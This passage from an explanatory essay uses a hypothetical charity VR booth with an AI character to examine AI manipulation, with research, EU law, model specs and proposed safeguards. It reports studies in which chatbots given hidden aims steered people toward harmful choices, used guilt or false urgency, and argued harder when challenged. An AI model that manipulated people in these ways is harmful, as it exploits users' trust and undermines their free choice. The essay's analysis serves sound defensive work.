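Tomaino (2026), in *From People to Prompts*, describes experiments in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or in the evening. Some believed they were chatting with another participant and others with an AI, but a language model wrote all the replies and argued against each participant's starting view. People who thought they had an AI partner argued back less and were more persuaded. In pilot studies, people rated AI as harder to persuade than a human, often because they thought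 it had no real opinions or had fixed ones, which would give them little reason to argue with it.

This is awkward for the charity, because the sign telling visitors that Ruth is an AI may also make them less likely to challenge her. The effect may not carry over to the booth, since Landes and colleagues found no such difference for moral advice, and Ruth's face and voice may make people respond to her more as they would to a person. Either way, hiding that she is an AI would be much worse. The charity could instead have Ruth invite objections and answer them properly.

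Visitors who do argue need a partner that can back down. *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) describes a study of 244 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. When they challenged a model's analysis, it argued harder and added emotional appeals instead of reconsidering. If a visitor tells Ruth that ten pounds a month is too much, she should say that's fine.

### Experiments with manipulative chatbots

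*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested how easily a chatbot with a hidden aim can lead people to a bad choice. The 233 participants were given imaginary decisions about either a purchase or an emotional problem, such as a conflict with a close friend. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. One harmful product, for example, was cheap at first but had a subscription that eventually cost more than the buyer's budget.

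Participants rated the options, talked to GPT-4o for at least ten turns and rated the options again. One version of the chatbot tried to help them. A second earned points for steering them to a particular harmful option. A third had the same hidden aim and a list of established manipulation techniques.

| Switched to a harmful option | Helpful chatbot | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and techniques |
|---|---|---|---|
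| Purchases | 35.8% | 62.3% | 59.6% |
| Emotional problems | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |

These figures come from the abstract. The results section gives 28.3% as the helpful chatbot's figure for purchases, but the gap is wide with either number.

The list of techniques made almost no difference to these rates, and Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden aim is enough to do harm. That goes slightly too far, because the chatbot without the list had not only a hidden aim but also each participant's personality scores and instructions to consider the vulnerabilities associated with them.

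At least three-quarters of the people in every manipulated group called the chatbot helpful, so the charity can't rule out manipulation by asking visitors whether Ruth was helpful. However, among people who discussed purchases, 13% of those with the second chatbot and 29% of those with the third mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without being asked.

The experiment was limited because the products didn't exist, the needs belonged to an imaginary user, and nobody lost any money. People may accept advice more readily about a problem that isn't theirs. GPT-4o is also an old model, and a newer one might refuse the instructions or follow them more skilfully.

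### What developers have measured

Google DeepMind has run a much larger test. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants considered a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. One group talked to a model that had a covert goal and was told to use manipulative tactics. Another talked to a model that had the covert goal but was told not to deceive anyone or invent information. A third read one-sided information cards.

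In the policy studies, participants could then sign a petition and donate part of a bonus (£3 in Britain) to a campaign group the researchers had invented. Both versions of the model got more people to agree to sign than the cards did, and the two versions didn't differ significantly. Neither significantly affected donations.

Akbulut and colleagues used another language model to check the policy conversations for eight manipulative tactics, including appeals to guilt and false urgency. It detected at least one in 30.3% of replies from the model instructed to manipulate, and in 8.8% of replies from the other model. So a goal can lead to some manipulation even when the prompt forbids deception. If each of Ruth's replies independently had the same 8.8% chance of containing a tactic, a visitor who heard five replies would have a 37% chance of hearing at least one (1 − 0.912⁵). The tactics probably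 cluster in certain conversations, which would lower that figure, but the charity would still have to check for them.

Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with *less* change in beliefs and behaviour. Casting suspicion on other people and making participants doubt their surroundings were associated with more change in beliefs. These are only correlations, and the researchers didn't correct them for multiple comparisons. The model may have used guilt mainly when someone was already resisting. Still, the model that used far more of these tactics was often no more successful, so a low sign-up rate wouldn't show that Ruth was behaving well.

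Other tests resemble the booth less closely. *CogManip* (2026) covers 13 models but uses GPT-4o to play the human user. Akbulut and colleagues found more manipulative tactics in simulated conversations than in real ones, so rates from simulated users may be too high. *Agentic Influence Campaigns* summarises a test in which Anthropic had a version of Claude Mythos Preview run influence operations on simulated social media, which is a different danger from manipulation in a private conversation. Google DeepMind's tests used only text, but King (2026) says in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* that the company will next examine how audio, video and images affect manipulation.

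### Six questions for the charity

Following Barnhill's advice, the charity can turn the disputed accounts into questions about particular features of the booth:

- **Truth.** Would the visitor still want to give after every false impression had been corrected?
- **Relevance.** Do the things that move the visitor have any bearing on whether to give?
- **Disclosure.** Does the visitor know who is trying to influence them, what for and by what means?
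- **Stopping.** Can the visitor leave or refuse without embarrassment?
- **Time.** Can the visitor decide after the strongest feeling has passed?
- **Endorsement.** If someone explained exactly how the influence worked, would the visitor be content with it?

The questions about truth and relevance come from Noggle's account, those about disclosure come from the hidden-influence account, and those about stopping and time come from the idea of manipulation as pressure. Klenk's account gives a reason to ask these questions, since a charity that never asks them is already being careless.

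The sign in the booth should say whether Ruth's replies are designed to answer questions or to increase donations, not only that Ruth is an AI. The economist Fabian Herweg, who worked on an experiment with biased AI investment advice, says in a University of Bayreuth press release (2026) that disclosing the use of AI isn't enough, because what matters is the objectives built into the system and the economic interests behind it.

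The charity can get some evidence of whether donors would endorse how they were persuaded. A month after the visit, it could send a random half of its new donors a plain explanation of how Ruth was made and how the software chose her replies, and send the other half an ordinary thank-you of the same length. Both messages would include the same cancellation link. If 12% cancel after the explanation and 4% after the thank-you, about 8% of those who got the explanation probably cancelled because they objected to what they learned.

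That figure could be too high or too low. Some people who object will never get round to cancelling, and an alarming explanation could put off people who had no real complaint. The month's delay matters because visitors who are still upset about Ruth may approve of anything that helped her.

### Five changes to the booth

Each variant below changes one thing about the acceptable version of the booth.

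| What changes | Where it fails | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The sign comes down, and visitors take Ruth for a real resident on a video link | Disclosure, truth | Manipulation |
| Ruth says the shelter will close on Friday, but it has money until spring | Truth | Manipulation |
| Ruth asks while the headset is still on, then waits and looks at the visitor | Stopping, perhaps time | Contested |
| With a notice on the sign, software reads pulse and pupils to choose which true story Ruth tells | Relevance, perhaps endorsement | Contested |
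| The visitor asks Ruth for a push to do something they keep putting off | Possibly none | Contested, but probably acceptable |

Removing the sign is wrong on every account of manipulation except the pressure account and the strictest version of the bypassing-reason account. Visitors would believe that this particular woman needed help, and would trust her answers as her own experience. The charity might say they are nearly right because the story came from real interviews, but they would still be wrong about her. The charity would also be deceiving the visitors who would have given anyway, even though the outcome for them is no worse.

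The false deadline is just as clear a case of manipulation if someone at the charity wrote it. The case is less clear if the model made the deadline up in conversation. On Noggle's original account, nobody at the charity has manipulated the visitor, because nobody there tried to make the visitor believe something false. On Klenk's account, the charity has manipulated the visitor if it didn't care whether such claims were true. On both accounts, the visitor has been misled and should be told the deadline was false.

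People will disagree about whether Ruth's silence after asking for money is manipulative. Anyone who asks for money has to wait for an answer, and refusing a piece of software hurts nobody's feelings. But Ruth is designed to seem like someone with feelings, and people can only get away from her by pulling off a headset in front of a queue. Waiting two seconds would be polite and waiting 20 would be pressure, but there is no theory for where the line falls between them. The charity can avoid the problem by having a member of staff ask at the desk.

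The sensors are harder to judge. The sign mentions their influence, so it isn't hidden, but visitors can't tell which turn in the conversation their pulse produced. Every story is true. Good storytellers also watch their audience, and few people would object if the software only slowed down when a visitor looked lost. But the software selects whatever gets the strongest reaction, so a visitor with a sick parent may hear a great deal about illness, whether or not illness explains much homelessness in the town. On Noggle's account this directs attention to the wrong things, and on Klenk's it is a clear case of carelessness. Someone who thinks manipulation has to be covert could reasonably disagree that this qualifies.

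The last variant is the most likely to divide people who agree about the rest. El-Sayed and colleagues point out that people willingly seek out persuasion when they want to lose weight or learn a skill. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a case in which a woman has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and a friend manipulates her into keeping to her decision. Some would say the friend does nothing wrong, while others think honest help would still have been better. A visitor who has meant to give for years is in a milder version of the woman's position and can reasonably ask Ruth to be blunt. The request doesn't permit Ruth to invent a deadline, and the visitor must be able to withdraw it at any point. It also counts for much less if a screen at the entrance suggested it.

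## Rules and safeguards for those who build or approve such experiences

A regulator has to decide whether the charity has broken a rule, even in cases that philosophers can leave open. The nearest thing to a law against AI manipulation is Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act. It doesn't apply to the charity's booth in a British shopping centre, but it would if the charity took the booth to Dublin.

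The EU first planned to ban only subliminal techniques. Amendments from the European Parliament added manipulative and deceptive ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. Fines for breaking the ban can reach €35 million or, for a company, 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In February 2025, the European Commission explained how it reads the ban in its *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*. Because the fines are so high, the Commission tells authorities there to interpret the ban narrowly.

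### The four parts of the ban

An authority has to establish that: (1) someone supplied or used an AI system; (2) the system used a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique; (3) the technique seriously impaired a person's ability to make an informed decision, leading them to a decision they otherwise wouldn't have made; and (4) that decision caused significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The charity uses an AI system, so only the last three are in doubt.

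**The technique.** The Act doesn't define its three kinds of technique, but the guidelines do. Subliminal influence works without the person being aware of it, for example through an image shown too briefly to notice. The guidelines list virtual reality among the technologies that make such influence more likely to succeed, but their example is a game whose headgear reads brain activity and covertly gets players to reveal things like bank details. A headset is therefore not suspect in itself. The virtual hands in the flat are a harder case because visitors know they have them but may not notice the change in associations that Banakou and colleagues describe. The guidelines count influence as subliminal when people are unaware of its effects on their opinions.

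Purposefully manipulative techniques aim to influence people in ways that undermine their free choice. The guidelines include influence that people notice but can't resist, which the philosophers' hidden-influence account leaves out. One example is background sound that makes users anxious, so a low hum under the landlord's phone call might count. The manipulation doesn't have to be intended, so a model that has learned to use guilt trips because they bring in donations can break the ban even if nobody at the charity asked for them.

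Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information, and staff who write the false Friday deadline into the script are plainly using one. If the model makes the deadline up, the European Commission may treat it as an incidental error, provided the supplier has warned users about the system's limits, built in safeguards and kept the system out of sensitive settings such as elections. Telling people that Ruth is an AI reduces the risk of deception, but the Commission warns in a footnote that a labelled chatbot can still mislead people badly enough to break the ban.

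**The impaired decision.** A minor influence on a decision isn't enough. Authorities normally ask how the technique would affect an average member of the group it targets, though they can consider a particular person when the system has heavily tailored its approach to that person. They don't have to prove that the technique has distorted anyone's decision, only that it is likely to. An informed decision requires knowing the options, their risks and benefits, and how the AI might affect one's own behaviour. A visitor who takes Ruth for a real resident lacks some of that knowledge. But someone who signs to end a 20-second silence may have all of it, so the authority would have to argue that the pressure was too strong to resist.

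**Significant harm** can be physical, psychological or financial, and can fall on someone other than the visitor. To judge whether harm is significant, authorities consider how severe it is, how long it lasts, whether it can be undone, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are.

### Why the charity would probably escape the ban

If the false deadline persuades 10,000 visitors in Dublin to give €10 a month for a year, the charity will have raised €1.2 million with a lie. The guidelines count scale as a reason to find harm significant, but they also require the effect on each individual to be material and significant. For most people, a €120 donation that they could cancel partway through won't meet that test.

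It might for a visitor who is already behind on the rent. Article 5(1)(b) separately bans AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation, but it too requires significant harm.

Distress is more serious than the money, and the ban is poorly suited to it. If someone who was evicted last year panics in the virtual flat, they are harmed by the scene, not by a decision that Ruth distorted. The Act's wording probably leaves that harm outside the ban. But the guidelines' examples are looser and include a companion app that makes its users emotionally dependent.

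The charity's good cause protects it less than the small sums do. The guidelines do not exempt manipulation for charity. The closest example is a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. The European Commission considers it unlikely to cause significant harm, because the benefits to the users' health outweigh their temporary discomfort. But those benefits go to the same people who bear the discomfort, so the example is no reason to think that beds for the shelter's residents could outweigh a serious loss to a donor.

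An honest version of Ruth wouldn't need this escape, because the guidelines treat persuasion as lawful when it appeals "to reason and emotions" while explaining the system's objectives, giving accurate information and leaving people free to choose. They also describe persuasion as aligning the interests of both sides, a description that fits selling better than giving. A donor gets nothing material for ten euros, though a donor who wants the shelter to have more beds does get something they want.

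The charity could deceive thousands of people without falling under a ban on "manipulative AI", although such a ban sounds as if it covers most of the consumer internet, as *EU AI Act prohibited practices* points out.

### Duties that don't depend on harm

Article 50 of the Act fills part of that gap. The provider of a chatbot must design it so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. Anyone who uses a deepfake must label it. A charity that builds Ruth and runs her under its own name would probably count as her provider. These duties have applied since August 2026 and don't depend on proof of harm, so taking down the sign in Dublin could break Article 50 even if it didn't break Article 5.

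The rules on sensors depend on where the booth stands. The Act bans AI that infers people's emotions from their bodies in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. The charity therefore could not legally use the pulse-reading version of Ruth in a school, however gentle her story. In a shopping centre, the same system counts as high-risk, which brings duties such as human oversight and checks on its data. An amendment postponed those duties for such systems until December 2027 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). The charity must already tell visitors that the system is reading their emotions.

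Telling users that a headset reads their emotions may not settle whether the practice is manipulative. The European Commission contrasts a system that openly analyses customers' emotions to help them with one that secretly picks the moment when a shopper is most likely to accept a higher price. The sensors in Ruth's headset would work openly, as the first system does, but they would serve the seller, as the second does.

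### What developers ask of their models

The company behind the model has its own rules, which apply in any country. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how its models should behave. The October 2026 revision, announced in OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, organises the document around five values. One is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

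*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage that applies to the visitor who keeps putting off giving. The model may raise things the person might care about on reflection, such as a deeper commitment that makes the harder choice the better one. But it should not treat its prediction of what the person would eventually decide as "a decision the user has already made". So Ruth could remind the visitor why they wanted to give, but she couldn't press for a signature on the grounds that they would thank her later.

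It is less clear how far the charity can change this. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of the Spec consists of defaults that users and developers can adjust, with firm limits only where people need protection. The charity can certainly ask the model to speak from Ruth's point of view, but it can't use the model for "targeted or scaled" manipulation. OpenAI (2025) had already ruled that out for everyone, and Mowshowitz found that the revision left these red lines unchanged. A guilt trip that every visitor to every booth hears could well count as scaled. The silence after the request is a difficult case, and Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't help with such cases.

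Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, is more specific about feelings. Claude may appeal to someone's emotions or self-interest only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. If Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, or expects them to be upset if they found out, it should treat that as a sign of manipulation. Claude should not manipulate users against their interests, for example through false urgency, whatever a business puts in its prompt. This rule covers the Friday deadline, although a charity could argue, as it might in Dublin, that ten pounds a month doesn't harm anyone's interests.

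These documents describe what the companies aim for. OpenAI admits that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec. *SpecEval (2025)* audited 16 models from six developers against published rules. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 84% on Anthropic's rules, and GPT-4.1 averaged 79% on OpenAI's but scored lower on avoiding political manipulation. Both models are now old, and newer ones may do better, but the charity still has to test the model it uses.

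It also has to look at its own instructions. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says the company aims to optimise its models' responses for the user's benefit and not for revenue. A prompt that tells Ruth to get as many sign-ups as possible works against that aim.

### Codes for fundraisers and for virtual reality

In Britain, the charity's most important rulebook is the Code of Fundraising Practice, which has little to do with technology. The Fundraising Regulator oversees the code, which bars charities from misleading donors, being unreasonably persistent or putting undue pressure on anyone to give. It has no threshold of significant harm, so it protects even a visitor who loses ten pounds. The regulator can investigate and publish its findings, but it can't fine anyone. A charity may still fear a published finding more than a distant European penalty, because it depends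 on donors' trust.

| Change to the booth | Does the EU ban cover the technique? | Rule more likely to apply |
|---|---|---|
| The sign comes down | Yes, as deception | Article 50 in the EU, the fundraising code in Britain |
| Staff script a false deadline | Yes, as deception | The fundraising code, on misleading donors |
| The model invents the deadline | Perhaps not, if it is an incidental error | The fundraising code, on misleading donors |
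| Ruth asks, then waits for 20 seconds | Possibly, as pressure people can't resist | The fundraising code, on undue pressure |
| Disclosed sensors choose her story | Doubtful | EU duties on emotion recognition, and data protection law |

Researchers have also proposed codes for VR itself. In *Real Virtuality* (2016), Michael Madary and Thomas Metzinger argue that experimenters should tell participants, before they consent, that VR can have lasting psychological effects and that some of its risks are unknown. *The Ethics of Realism in Virtual and Augmented Reality* (Slater and colleagues, 2020) considers the effects of virtual scenes becoming harder to tell from real ones, including effects on people after they leave. Both papers' recommendations are voluntary and were written before language models could play a character like Ruth.

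Newer laws on humanlike AI mostly concern companions that people return to for months. Since January 2026, California has required operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who talk about suicide, but its definition requires a relationship that continues over several conversations, so it wouldn't cover Ruth's ten minutes. In December 2025, China's internet regulator proposed rules that would ban emotional manipulation by humanlike AI services and require them to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use. The reminder wouldn't help the booth's visitors, but "emotional manipulation" is a good description of the danger they face.

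### Safeguards at the booth

The charity could follow all these rules and still treat its visitors badly. The safeguards below go further, but researchers have tested few of them.

**Notice before entry.** Before visitors put on the headset, the charity should tell them that Ruth is an AI character, that the scene shows an eviction, that someone will ask for money, and what Ruth's replies are designed to achieve. The experiments by Tomaino and by Landes and colleagues tested only the effect of believing that an AI is speaking, not the effect of a notice about the system's aims. The charity could show half its visitors a sign reading only "Ruth is an AI" and the other half a sign that adds "and her replies are meant to raise money", then compare how many in each group question her and how many give.

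Visitors should be able to end the scene by saying "stop" or pressing one large button, and Ruth should never try to talk them out of it. A curtain would also help, since it is easier for people to take off a headset when the queue can't see them. There seems to be no published test of whether an easier exit reduces pressure to donate, but the charity can record when people leave. If many stop during the landlord's call, that part of the scene is probably too harsh.

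A member of staff should debrief visitors, explaining which parts of the scene came from interviews, which the model made up and what was left out. Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975) tested debriefing in a different setting in *Perseverance in Self-Perception and Social Perception*. They asked people to tell real suicide notes from fake ones and gave them false scores. Even after learning that the scores were invented, people who had been told they did well still thought they were good at the task. The false impression largely disappeared only when the experimenter also explained how such impressions survive correction. Telling visitors that most residents are single men may therefore not be enough. Staff could also explain that people tend to keep picturing Ruth even after hearing the figures, and then check what visitors believe a week later.

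Ruth shouldn't ask for money. The charity could ask the next day, in a message to visitors who have agreed to receive one. This will probably reduce sign-ups, but nobody has measured by how much for an AI character in a headset.

A trial could show whether a charity loses lasting supporters by waiting a day before asking visitors to sign up. Suppose 60 of 1,000 visitors sign up when staff ask at once and 35 of another 1,000 sign up when the message comes a day later, but 25 from each group are still paying after a year. Waiting would have lost the charity some early payments but no lasting supporters. If 45 of the first group were still paying, waiting would have lost it 20 lasting supporters, and the charity would have to decide how much money it was willing to give up so that visitors could decide more calmly.

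**The software should not use body signals to increase pressure.** The simplest rule is not to collect pulse or pupil data. If the charity wants to use the sensors for comfort, the software could be allowed only to slow the scene or offer a break. The evidence that this matters comes from Wei and colleagues' chatbot study, which didn't test donations or whether a comfort-only rule works. An engineer can still check that the software follows the rule by feeding it different pulse readings and confirming that Ruth's words stay the same.

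**Care for distressed visitors.** Some visitors to a housing charity's booth will be in danger of losing their own homes. Staff should ask beforehand whether the subject might upset them, offer a version without the flat, and keep a quiet place nearby. If a visitor says they are about to be evicted, the model playing Ruth should drop the character, say where to get help and end the scene. Nobody should then ask that visitor for money. These measures are untested in booths like this one. Before opening, staff can play visitors in trouble, sometimes only hinting at it, and count how often the model fails to notice.

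**Published results.** The charity should register the outcomes it will measure before it starts, then publish all the results, along with Ruth's prompt and the number of complaints. This safeguard has the best evidence, though that evidence comes from medicine. Kaplan and Irvin (2015) compared large American heart trials from before and after researchers had to register their main outcome in advance. The share reporting a benefit fell from 17 of 30 to 2 of 25. Other things changed over those years, so registration may not explain the whole drop.

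A satisfaction score can't replace those outcomes. Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage* (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations for signs that the AI was undermining users' judgement. Users tended to rate such conversations highly at the time. They gave lower ratings when they seemed to have acted on the AI's advice and regretted it, but those who had come to believe something false usually stayed satisfied. Visitors who leave the booth with a wrong idea of homelessness may also be highly satisfied, so the charity should publish what visitors believed as well as how much they gave.
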